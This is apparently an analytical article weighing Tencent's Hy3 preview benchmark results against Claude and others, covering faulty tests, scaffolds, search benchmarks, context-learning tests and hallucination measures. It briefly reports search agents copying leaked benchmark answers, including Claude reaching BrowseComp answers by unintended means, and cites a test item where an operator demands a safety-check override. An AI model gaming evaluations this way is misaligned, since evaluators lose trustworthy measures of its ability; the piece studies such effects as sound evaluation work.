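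Terminal-Bench is a less independent check than it looks. Its tasks are newer, but Tencent released Hy2 only four weeks after version 2.0 came out, and Hy3 preview more than five months after. Any leak of the tasks into training data would probably favour Hy3 preview.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI's second complaint comes from an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

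The most common flaw was a test that required a detail not in the issue. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. Other tests check for more than the task describes. One SymPy task describes a single fault, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all of them.

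Sources disagree on how common such flaws are. Brand and Denain examined 40 tasks that the leading systems had failed and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is invalid. The 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found already make up 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI audited only the hard tasks.

Flaws of this kind make correct work fail whichever model produced it, so they don't explain why Hy3 preview did better than Hy2. They may hide part of the gain. If neither model solved any of the 82 tasks, Tencent's scores on the other 418 would be 63% for Hy2 and 89% for Hy3 preview, a gain of nearly 26 points. The flaws matter more near the top of the scale. An honest model that never guessed an unstated detail could score about 84% at most, so Claude's 80.8% would be close to the limit, and the 6.4-point gap could understate the difference in ability.

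Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the patch didn't fix the fault or broke something else. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points below the benchmark score.

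METR doesn't conclude that the benchmark is useless for comparing models. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. But the study included no Tencent models, and METR found that GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models. Two models with similar scores may therefore produce different numbers of usable patches, so the scores of 74.4 for Hy3 preview and 80.8 for Claude are a poor guide to how they compare in practice. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance improves more slowly than test scores. If that holds for Tencent's models, the gain in usable patches is smaller than 21 points.

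### Dependence on the scaffold

A scaffold can change a score by as much as a new model does, and this is the objection that most affects the comparison between Tencent's own models. Brand and Denain note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. That difference of almost 25 points, with no change to the model, is larger than the entire gain from Hy2 to Hy3 preview.

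Terminal-Bench has the same problem. On its public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6's scores in two scaffolds differ by 8 points. Hardware also affects scores. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic changed only the containers' computing resources, and scores differed by 6 points between the smallest and largest allocations.

If Tencent ran Hy2 and Hy3 preview in the same scaffold with the same resources, much of this cancels out. In its written account of the results, Tencent doesn't say whether it did, which reasoning setting it used for Hy3 preview, or which of the two versions of Hy2 it tested. Comparing Hy2 Instruct with Hy3 preview on "high" would show a much larger gain than comparing two models that both reason at length.

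Even a shared scaffold may suit one model better than the other. The July version's scores varied little between scaffolds, so Hy3 preview may not be very sensitive to the choice either, but Hy2 may have been. Brand and Denain found that some models often fail to call the tools they are given, which ends the attempt even if the model could have fixed the bug. If Hy2 had this trouble, part of the 21.4-point gain comes from Hy3 preview using tools more reliably. That helps anyone who wants an agent, but it is a different improvement from being better at finding bugs.

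The gain over Hy2 is probably large, since it appears on two quite different tests and is too big to be sampling error, but its exact size is much less certain than the figure of 21.4 implies. The gap to Claude is even less certain, because the two scores probably come from different companies' set-ups. Replacing Anthropic's figure with Epoch AI's 79% would reduce the gap from 6.4 points to 4.6, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that upgrading its own scaffold in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

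### Claude after Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 11 weeks before Hy3 preview. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 as successors to Opus 4.6. Anthropic has also added a more capable tier, sold as Fable for general use and Mythos for approved organisations. Epoch AI's overall index of model ability ranked Opus 4.6 second of 155 models at its release and now ranks it 37th of 240.

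SWE-bench Verified soon became too easy for these models. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.6% for Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. Fable 5 failed about 25 tasks, roughly a fifth as many as Hy3 preview did.

Mythos 5 failed at most 23 of the 500 tasks, so it solved at least 59 of the 82 that reviewers in OpenAI's audit thought extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized details of the fixes, or it may be good at predicting what a project's programmers would have done. The reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some of the tasks. Whatever the explanation, a difference of a few points between scores this high is hard to interpret.

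OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder leaks there. R&D World reports SWE-bench Pro scores of 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 80.0% for Fable 5. Terminal-Bench is now at version 4.0, which allows an agent eight hours per task and drops tasks that all the latest models solve every time.

By November 2026, the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* no longer included SWE-bench Verified. It used two newer coding tests, on which Anthropic's model led OpenAI's and Google's:

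| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | FrontierSWE v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 62.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1 | 61.2 |

These are Anthropic's figures, and the scaffold problem also applies to them. The newer tests leave more room for improvement. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored almost 17 points more than Fable 5.1 but still scored below 50%.

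## Web search: what BrowseComp and WideSearch measured

Hy3 preview scored 67.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, while Hy2 scored 28.7%. This 38-point gain is larger than either coding gain. On WideSearch, a test of collecting large tables of information, Hy3 preview scored 70.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2. These scores depend on a search engine and on web pages that keep changing, so they are harder to compare than the coding scores.

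### BrowseComp: one hidden fact

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions on subjects such as science, history, politics and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. The benchmark's creators also confirmed that ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built for long searches, couldn't solve them.

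One of OpenAI's sample questions asks for the title of a paper published between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The first author did their undergraduate degree at Dartmouth College, and the fourth author did theirs at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone who has the title can check it in minutes by looking up those two people. Finding it is much harder, because the conference accepted thousands of papers in those years and papers don't normally list their authors' undergraduate colleges.

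The agent submits one answer, and a grader, usually another language model, compares it with the correct one. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, with no partial credit.

### WideSearch: a complete table

A WideSearch task involves a great many facts, most of them easy to find individually. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned real users' requests into 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They discarded any question that a model could answer from memory, or that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. On a sample of 100 tasks, people took an average of 2 hours 20 minutes and consulted 44 pages per task.

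In one task, the agent must list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. A scoring program matches the agent's rows to the correct ones by date and then compares the cells. It requires an exact match for some columns and uses a language model to judge others, such as venues, whose names people write in different ways.

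The benchmark has three measures. The success rate counts only perfect tables. Row F1 gives credit for each row that is entirely correct, and item F1 for each correct cell. F1 combines precision P (the share of the agent's entries that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct entries that the agent found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an agent returns 400 of the 533 concerts and gets the venue wrong in 100 of them. Its success rate is zero. Its 300 fully correct rows give a row F1 of 64%, and its 1,900 correct cells out of the 2,000 it submitted give an item F1 of 81%.

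Hy3 preview's 70.2 is probably an item F1, although the press reported the score without naming the measure. When Wong and colleagues tested models in 2025, the best average success rate was 5.1%, the best average row F1 was 38.5, and the best average item F1 was 62.2. People working alone reached 20%, 69.2 and 82.4 on the same measures. An item F1 of 70.2 is plausible for 2026, while a success rate of 70.2% would be very surprising.

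An agent can get an item F1 of 70.2 on a table after finding only 54% of the cells, if every cell it fills in is correct. Wong and colleagues found that recall was well below precision for the models they tested, so missing rows are probably a bigger problem than wrong ones for users of such an agent.

### How a search agent works, and where it fails

A search agent has two main tools. One sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of links with short extracts. The other opens a page and returns its text or a summary. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use these tools in a loop, following Yao's ReAct method.

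Searching for the whole conference question would probably turn up nothing useful. The agent might instead search for Dartmouth graduates who work on language technology, open one person's home page, look for papers from the right conference and years, and then look up the fourth author of each. Its notes are text in the context window that records which candidates it has ruled out and which are still open. After each page, the model decides whether to search again, open another link or answer. Ideally it stops when one paper meets every condition, but it may run out of tokens first.

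Wong and colleagues found that models often gave up after a failed search and answered from memory or incomplete results. DeepSeek-R1 made about three searches per task, opened fewer than two pages, and had the lowest item F1 of the models tested. But more searching doesn't guarantee a better table. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 made 22 searches per task with thinking on, compared with eight for Claude Sonnet 4, yet scored almost ten points lower. It opened only about one page per task, which may be part of the reason.

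A thorough search agent can fill its context window. Reading 44 pages of 5,000 tokens each would use 220,000 tokens, most of Hy3 preview's window, before the model had written any reasoning. One remedy is **compaction**, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The agent can then work for far longer than its context window would otherwise allow, but it loses anything the summary leaves out, such as a name that becomes important only twenty pages later.

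Agents also rely on the wrong pages. Wong and colleagues describe models that misread a source or applied accurate information from it where it didn't belong. For the concert table, a tour schedule from early 2024 would list three Vienna shows that the organisers cancelled that August. Copying them would barely change the item F1 of a 533-row table. On BrowseComp, a similar mistake about one person early in the search could easily lead to a wrong answer, which scores zero.

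### The scores

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Hy3 preview | 67.1 | 70.2 |
| Hy2 | 28.7 | |

As with the coding tests, the scores for Tencent's models trace back to its launch charts. Press coverage also puts Hy3 preview above GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 on WideSearch. The text of Tencent's model page names both search benchmarks but gives no scores. Claude's BrowseComp score of 83.7% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. Without a WideSearch score for Hy2, only BrowseComp provides evidence that Tencent's models improved at search.

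Hy2 answered about 363 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly, and Hy3 preview about 850. The failure rate fell from 71% to 33%, while Claude's was 16%. With that many questions, the standard error of the gain is only about 1.8 points, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain a 38-point gain. A more serious doubt is whether Tencent tested both models the same way.

### Did the models have the same set-up?

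Tencent credits its coding and search results to rebuilt reinforcement learning systems and larger-scale training tasks. In its written account, Tencent doesn't name the search tool, describe how the agent managed its context, or give the number of attempts. As with the coding tests, it doesn't say whether Hy2 and Hy3 preview had the same set-up.

The search tool matters because BrowseComp uses the live web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that an outside company controls which pages the search engine covers, how it ranks them and which extracts it shows, and can change any of these between tests. If Tencent took Hy2's score from tests in December and ran Hy3 preview in April, the two models may have searched with noticeably different tools. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a fixed collection of pages. The same paper identifies 232 BrowseComp questions, about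 18% of the total, that can be answered from English Wikipedia alone.

Anthropic describes its own test in much more detail. Claude could search, open pages and run code, and it compacted its context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 10 million. That total is about 38 times Hy3 preview's context window. Anthropic found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens made a substantial difference on very hard questions. If Tencent allowed Hy3 preview only a single context window, the 17-point gap to Claude is partly due to the smaller token limit.

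A larger token allowance also helps some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved with more tokens, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5, so a new model can improve greatly on its predecessor without a larger token budget. Hy2 may have been like Sonnet 4.5 and made little use of a longer search. If so, giving both Tencent models the same generous limit would have widened the gap between them, and it would be fair to credit the difference to the newer model.

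Other choices had smaller or less predictable effects. When Anthropic had one agent delegate the searching to several others, Claude's score rose by only 2.8 points, to 86.6%. Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp with thinking switched off, so the usual advice to turn up reasoning for hard tasks may not apply to search.

The number of attempts could matter more than any of these. If Hy2 had four independent attempts at each question and a single success counted, its expected score would be

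1 − (1 − 0.287)⁴ ≈ 0.74

which is higher than Hy3 preview's 67.1%. The real figure would be much lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Tencent is also unlikely to have compared one attempt by Hy2 with the best of several by Hy3 preview, since that would be plainly misleading.

For WideSearch, the effect of extra attempts is easier to estimate. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) reports both the average of four attempts and the best of four, so an unlabeled score of 70.2 could be either. In tests by Wong and colleagues, taking the best of four instead of the average raised the item F1 of single agents by 9 to 16 points. Splitting the work among several agents raised the average by 3 to 7 points. Claude leads Hy3 preview by 7 points, so a difference in either the scoring method or the use of multiple agents could account for most or all of the gap.

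Outside researchers don't always run the full BrowseComp test either, because searches cost money. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used a random sample of 200 questions and a separate grading model, xVerify-9B. For a score like Hy3 preview's, the standard error is 3.3 points with 200 questions, compared with 1.3 on the full test. Small differences between published BrowseComp scores may therefore mean very little, even before allowing for different search tools.

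### Answers on the web

A search agent can also find the benchmark's answers online. As more researchers use BrowseComp, its questions and answers appear in papers, leaderboards and published logs. An agent that comes across one of these pages can copy the answer without solving the problem. Unlike the contamination of coding benchmarks, this happens during the test, although leaked BrowseComp answers could also enter training data.

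Wang and colleagues studied the effect of leaked benchmark answers on the web using medical questions, mainly with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. They distinguish pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain a question or its source, and pages that give both question and answer. The agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older exam set. When it found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. But it would have solved many of those questions anyway, and the largest increase in a benchmark's overall score was about 4%.

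In March 2026, a better detection system found more cases in which Claude had reached a BrowseComp answer by unintended means. There were three in the single-agent test, and Anthropic lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. There were 11 in the multi-agent test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, Claude still answered eight correctly. These are only the cases that earlier checks had missed, so they don't show how much leaks would have raised the score without any checks.

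Leaks probably favoured Hy3 preview if Tencent tested it later than Hy2, because more answers would have been online by then. But they are unlikely to explain much of the gain. Hy3 preview answered about 486 more questions correctly than Hy2, and a 4-point increase from leaks would account for only 51 of them.

### How much of the gain belongs to the model

If leaks added 4 points to Hy3 preview's score and none to Hy2's, and only Hy3 preview used several agents, which added another 3 points, about 31 of the 38 points gained would remain. For the model itself to account for less than half of the gain, differences in the search tool, compaction, reasoning settings and number of attempts would have to add at least 12 more points.

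That is possible, given how much the scaffold can change a SWE-bench Verified score. But it would mean that Tencent gave Hy2 a considerably worse set-up than it gave Hy3 preview. Hy3 preview's large gain on Terminal-Bench also suggests that the model itself became much better at long tasks with tools, including ones that don't depend on a search engine. The model probably accounts for well over half of the 38 points, but without Tencent's settings for both tests it isn't possible to say whether its share is closer to 20 points or to the full 38.

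## Reasoning, long documents and made-up facts: Tencent's tests and outside tests

In a launch-day column, Tencent (2026) itself said it was moving away from leaderboards that developers can easily game. It said it would rely more on questions it wrote itself, the latest exams, human judges and trials in its products. In its English announcement, Tencent referred more mildly to "authentic evaluation beyond standard benchmarks".

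This policy is sensible because solutions to SWE-bench Verified have leaked, but it also gives Tencent more control over the evidence. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, provides a partial check, and its results on science questions are close to Tencent's. The evidence on made-up facts is much weaker. The most alarming figure, a hallucination rate of 87%, comes from a page with basic factual errors about the model.

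### Two recent exams

Tencent tested Hy3 preview on the spring 2026 qualifying exam for mathematics PhD students at Tsinghua University's Qiuzhen College. The model averaged 88.4 over three runs, which Tencent calls the best result by a Chinese model. It scored 87.8 on the 2025 Chinese high school biology olympiad. Both numbers come from Tencent's launch charts.

New exams are useful tests because their questions have had little time to reach the training data. This applies well to the mathematics exam, which took place in the same season as the release. The olympiad is less reliable in this respect because it was nearly four months old, if not older, when Tencent released the model, and its questions and worked answers could easily have been online by then.

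An exam is also a small sample. Suppose the mathematics paper had 20 questions, each simply right or wrong. The standard error of the score would be

√(0.884 × 0.116 / 20) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 points. Partial marks would reduce this somewhat. As with Terminal-Bench, averaging several runs doesn't make up for having so few questions. Marking is another uncertainty, because someone has to judge whether a proof holds, and Tencent's written account doesn't say who did. The result is decent evidence that Hy3 preview can solve graduate-level problems it hasn't seen before. It is weak evidence that the model beats a rival a few points behind.

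### CL-bench: learning from a supplied text

Tencent and Fudan University built a larger test, CL-bench, to measure what they call context learning, which means learning something new from a text supplied with the question and using it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 500 such texts, or contexts, with 1,899 tasks. Yao Shunyu is a co-author. The contexts include the laws of an invented country, manuals for new products and tables of experimental data. They average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000.

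To prevent models from answering from memory, experts invented material, altered real material or chose very obscure sources. This seems to have worked, since the model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

One context is the documentation for a fictional drone delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. The model must turn an operator's requests into a program outline, using only documented functions, and must refuse anything unsafe. The operator wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling force_launch_override().

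No such function exists. A correct answer must include that fact and a legal alternative that requests airspace through a function described in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro refused the override, but its alternative left out the airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements and got no credit.

That strictness explains much of why CL-bench scores are so low. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements per task, and a model has to meet all of them. If it met each one independently with probability p, the share of tasks it solved would be roughly

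p^16.6

The Think version of Hy2 solved 17.2% of the tasks, which corresponds to a probability p of about 0.90 of meeting each requirement. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7%, for a p of about 0.92. These probabilities are rough because real requirements aren't independent, but they suggest that a model can meet most of a user's requirements and still fail five tasks out of six.

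GPT-5.1 also acted as the judge. Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of its assessments, and the checkers judged over 90% of them accurate. Two other judge models agreed with GPT-5.1 at a similar rate. The requirements look fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 specification items from the benchmark and found a basis for 95.5% of them in the task or its context. Only 0.4% had no such basis, and the rest were too short to judge.

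Hy2 scored 17.2%, which placed it sixth of the ten models and exactly at their average. It did well on legal and regulatory rules, solving 36.6% of those tasks, but solved only 8.9% of the tasks that involve finding patterns in data or working through a simulation.

Tencent claims "solid gains" in context learning for Hy3 preview but gives no CL-bench score in its text. Any gain would also be harder to interpret than Hy2's score. Dou and colleagues finished the test after Hy2's release, so Hy2 can't have trained on it. They published it in February 2026, before the release of Hy3 preview, and recommended training future models on similar material. Such training is a legitimate way to teach a useful skill, but a higher score could then partly reflect practice at this type of task.

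### CL-bench Life: group chats and personal records

*CL-bench Life* (2026), the companion test, does include a published score for Hy3 preview. It replaces manuals and legal codes with untidy material people have on their phones, such as group chats, notes and exercise logs. It has 405 tasks, and its contexts average 19,400 tokens. The longest, at about 171,000 tokens, would fill two thirds of Hy3 preview's context window.

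In one task, the members of a book club use a long group chat to plan a "fancy" dinner in November. They change the date and venue, mention conflicting commitments and go off topic. The model has to work out the final plan, who will attend, who made the arrangements and whether the plan fits what the group said it wanted. Searching for the word "dinner" isn't enough, because a later message may cancel an earlier one.

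The researchers ran each model three times, at high reasoning effort where it had that setting. These were the five best:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Failures that ignored relevant material (%) | Failures that misused it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.3 | 36.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0 | 38.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9 | 44.4 | 77.8 |
| Hy3 preview | 15.7 | 35.2 | 84.2 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 15.5 | 41.4 | 80.2 |

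With 405 tasks, the standard error of Hy3 preview's score is about 1.8 points, so its fourth-place ranking is uncertain. It could plausibly be as good as Claude Opus 4.6 or slightly worse than ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro. Its lead over DeepSeek V3.2, which solved 9.5%, is more likely to be real.

The types of error are more informative than the rank. A failed answer can contain several types, so the percentages add up to more than 100. When Hy3 preview failed, it was the least likely of the ten models to have overlooked relevant material or broken a formatting instruction, but the second most likely to have misread the material or put it together wrongly. In group chats, a frequent mistake was attributing a statement to the wrong person, so the names in its meeting summaries are probably worth checking.

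Breaking the scores down further soon leaves very small samples. Hy3 preview scored highest of the ten models on personal notes, diaries and to-do lists, at 20.0%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.4. But that category has only 45 tasks, so the difference is about two tasks.

Tencent's team helped write this test and ran it on Tencent's own model, which is a reason for caution. But the team ranked that model fourth and published the data, so others can repeat the comparison. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* and *CL-bench Life* both take their results from the public leaderboard, so they don't count as repeats.

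### Tests only Tencent can run

Tencent also named three private sets of programming tasks. Hy-Backend covers the server side of applications, Hy-Vibe Bench is based on how real users develop software with a model, and Hy-SWE Max contains especially hard software engineering tasks. Tencent says Hy3 preview is competitive with other open-weight models on all three.

Tencent's private tests are much less useful to outsiders than to Tencent, because outsiders can't inspect the questions, check the marking or run another model on them. But private questions are less likely to leak, and they can resemble the work that Tencent's customers do. Tencent also had a commercial reason to want accurate results, since it was about to put the model into its own products.

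Tencent could also have selected benchmarks that favour its model. According to LongPort's *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join*, the team built more than 50 benchmarks. If Hy3 preview were exactly as good as a rival and each test were a coin toss, it would win about 25 of 50, leaving plenty of favourable results to publish. There is no evidence that Tencent chose its three benchmarks this way, but readers can't rule it out.

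Tencent's product trials have the same weakness. The company says that Hy3 preview raised the success rate for generating slides in Tencent Docs by 20% over Hy2, but doesn't give the starting rate. For the July version, Tencent had 270 experts compare models on tasks from their own work without knowing which model was which. Hy3 averaged 2.67 out of 4, and GLM-5.1 averaged 2.51. The design is good, but Tencent doesn't give the number of tasks or how much the ratings varied, so readers can't tell whether the 0.16-point lead is meaningful.

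### Artificial Analysis's results

Artificial Analysis ran its own tests of Hy3 preview with reasoning on. Tencent also reports scores for two of these tests, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions that are difficult even for people with doctorates. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 specialist questions from many disciplines.

Two other pages reproduce Artificial Analysis's data. Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026) gives the scores as of 28 April, but omits the decimal point in two of them. Design for Online's *Tencent* lists lower scores, apparently for the model with reasoning off.

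| Test | Tencent | Artificial Analysis, 28 April | Artificial Analysis, later | Apparently without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 73.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 30 | 25.5 | 27.8 | 6.3 |
| AA-LCR, long documents (%) | | 54.7 | 64.7 (v1.1) | |
| SciCode, scientific programming (%) | | 41.2 | | 39.4 |
| IFBench, following instructions (%) | | 63.1 | 63.1 | |
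| Terminal-Bench Hard (%) | | 34.1 | 34.1 | |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (%) | | 92.7 | 92.7 | |
| CritPt, research physics (%) | | | 4.6 | |
| Intelligence Index | | 41.9 | | 33.7 |

The gaps between Tencent's and Artificial Analysis's scores on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam give no reason to think Tencent exaggerated. On GPQA Diamond, the gap amounts to one question out of 198. On Humanity's Last Exam it is 2.2 points, but Artificial Analysis's own score rose by about as much after April, presumably because it changed how it runs or marks the test. Tencent's score of 30 also has an asterisk on the model's download page, which may indicate a non-standard version of the exam, such as one without the image questions, since Hy3 preview can only read text.

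The last column matters for anyone using the model with its default setting, no reasoning. If those scores are what they appear to be, turning reasoning off lowers Hy3 preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam by three quarters but its SciCode score by less than 2 points.

The remaining results vary widely. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model acts as a phone company's support agent and must follow company rules while guiding a simulated customer through a repair. Its score of 92.7% is close to the maximum. CritPt sets about 70 unpublished research-level physics problems, and the model's 4.6% amounts to about three of them. Compared with its 88.4 on the mathematics exam, this suggests how far passing an advanced exam is from doing research. Terminal-Bench Hard is a different set of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the model's 34.1% on it doesn't contradict Tencent's 54.4% on the other.

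AA-LCR tests long-document reasoning with questions that require combining information from several documents, typically about 100,000 tokens in all. Hy3 preview's score rose from 54.7% to 64.7% because Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test, not because the model improved.

### The Intelligence Index and its versions

The same problem affects the overall Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. Hy3 preview scored 41.9 in April, which ranked 72nd of 521 entries and was well above the median of 28 for open-weight models of similar size. The model produced 120 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 47 million.

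Judging by the component scores, this was version 4.0 of the index, which combined ten tests. Version 4.1 dropped IFBench and replaced the telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard tests with newer ones, as the list in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort)とHy3* shows. By version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis had also removed GPQA Diamond and SciCode and switched to a smaller, refined edition of Humanity's Last Exam.

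An index score for Hy3 preview is comparable only with scores from the same version of the index. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.4% for the preview to 78% for the July version. Doubleword's *Hy3-FP8* lists the July version at 25.3 on version 4.3 of the index, which would wrongly suggest a steep decline if compared with the preview's 41.9 on a different index version.

### How a model can know science and still make things up

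None of the tests so far reveals what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. GPQA Diamond even rewards guessing, because each question has four options and a wrong answer costs nothing. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 86.7% could therefore come from a model that works out about 82% of the questions and guesses the remainder.

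Artificial Analysis designed its AA-Omniscience test to penalise this. The questions concern specialist facts, and the model can decline to answer. Let c be the percentage of questions it answers correctly, w the percentage it gets wrong and u the percentage it leaves without a full answer, mostly by declining. The two main measures are

Omniscience Index = c − w

hallucination rate = w / (w + u)

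The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, rather than directly measuring how often a typical reply is false.

Suppose two models have exactly the same knowledge. Each can work out 82 of 100 multiple-choice science questions and knows 30 of 100 obscure facts. One usually guesses when it is stuck and the other usually declines:

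| | Guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the science questions | 86.5 | 82 |
| Obscure facts: correct | 30 | 30 |
| Obscure facts: wrong | 63 | 14 |
| Obscure facts: declined | 7 | 56 |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 20% |
| Omniscience Index | −33 | 16 |

The cautious model leaves blank all 18 science questions it can't solve. The model that guesses looks better on the science test and much worse on the other test.

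Real models show the same pattern. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest Omniscience Index of the listed models, at 13. It answered 54% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 88%. Only five models scored above zero, so negative scores were normal at the time.

### The claim of an 87% hallucination rate

SpecPicks' *Hy3-Preview vs DeepSeek V4 Flash* (2026) gives Hy3 preview a hallucination rate of 87% and an Omniscience Index of −35, and attributes both to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's page for the model lists results for seven tests, but AA-Omniscience isn't one of them, so the page doesn't confirm either number.

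SpecPicks is a poor substitute. It describes Hy3 preview as a dense network of 32 billion parameters and reports how fast it runs on a single consumer graphics card. The model actually has 295 billion parameters, far too many to fit on such a card. SpecPicks also gives the model's Intelligence Index score in April as 31, when it was 41.9, and misreads the 87% as meaning that seven out of eight factual claims contain a fabrication.

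The two figures could still be right. SpecPicks does have the correct CritPt score, so some of its data may well come from Artificial Analysis. The figures are also consistent with each other. Combining the two definitions gives

c − 0.87 × (100 − c) = −35

and so c ≈ 28. Hy3 preview would have answered about 28% of the questions correctly, got 63% wrong and declined the other 9%. An accuracy of 28% is believable for a model whose base version scored 26% on SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions. But someone could make up two numbers that fit together, and the sensible position is that Hy3 preview's hallucination rate on this test is unknown.

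### Tencent's own figures

When Tencent launched Hy3 preview in April, it said that the model produced "no hallucinations" in its evaluation of slide generation and speculated much less than Hy2 when answering customers. In July, Tencent reported that the hallucination rate in its internal evaluations had fallen from 12.5% to 5.4%, and the rate of commonsense errors from 25.4% to 12.7%. The earlier figures are presumably for the preview, which would mean that it made up content in about one in eight of Tencent's test cases.

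Tencent says these evaluations reflect real-world scenarios, and 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy3正式发布* (2026) lists the result under product experience. Many such requests probably come with a document or search results, whereas AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers. Tencent doesn't define its rate, which most naturally means the share of all responses that contain something invented. That share would have a different denominator from Artificial Analysis's measure.

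That alone can make a huge difference. Imagine 1,000 requests, with the first row as a possible starting point and the other two as different ways of reaching 5.4%:

| | Correct | Invented | Declined | Invented, as a share of all requests | Invented, as a share of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 860 | 125 | 15 | 12.5% | 89% |
| After, with more correct answers | 931 | 54 | 15 | 5.4% | 78% |
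| After, with more refusals | 860 | 54 | 86 | 5.4% | 39% |

The same model could therefore have a rate of 12.5% on Tencent's measure and one near 90% on Artificial Analysis's. Tencent published no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the rate fell to 5.4% because the July version admitted ignorance more often or because it got more answers right. Tencent's stated aim was for the model to answer when it has grounds and say when evidence is missing, which suggests more refusals.

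One test of memory does cover the July version, although some of its authors work for Tencent. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, given as both 26 and 27 August 1910. Without documents or a search tool, Hy3 gave every documented answer and no wrong ones 42.6% of the time, gave only some of the documented answers 54.0% of the time, and failed on the other 3.4%. Among the ten open-weight models tested with over 100 billion parameters, only Kimi K3 gave complete answers more often, at 52.4%.

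These results suggest that the July version has retained a good deal of information, but often presents one account of a disputed fact as the only one. They don't show how often it guesses, because Pan and colleagues count an admission of ignorance and an invented date as the same kind of failure.

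## Where the gains came from

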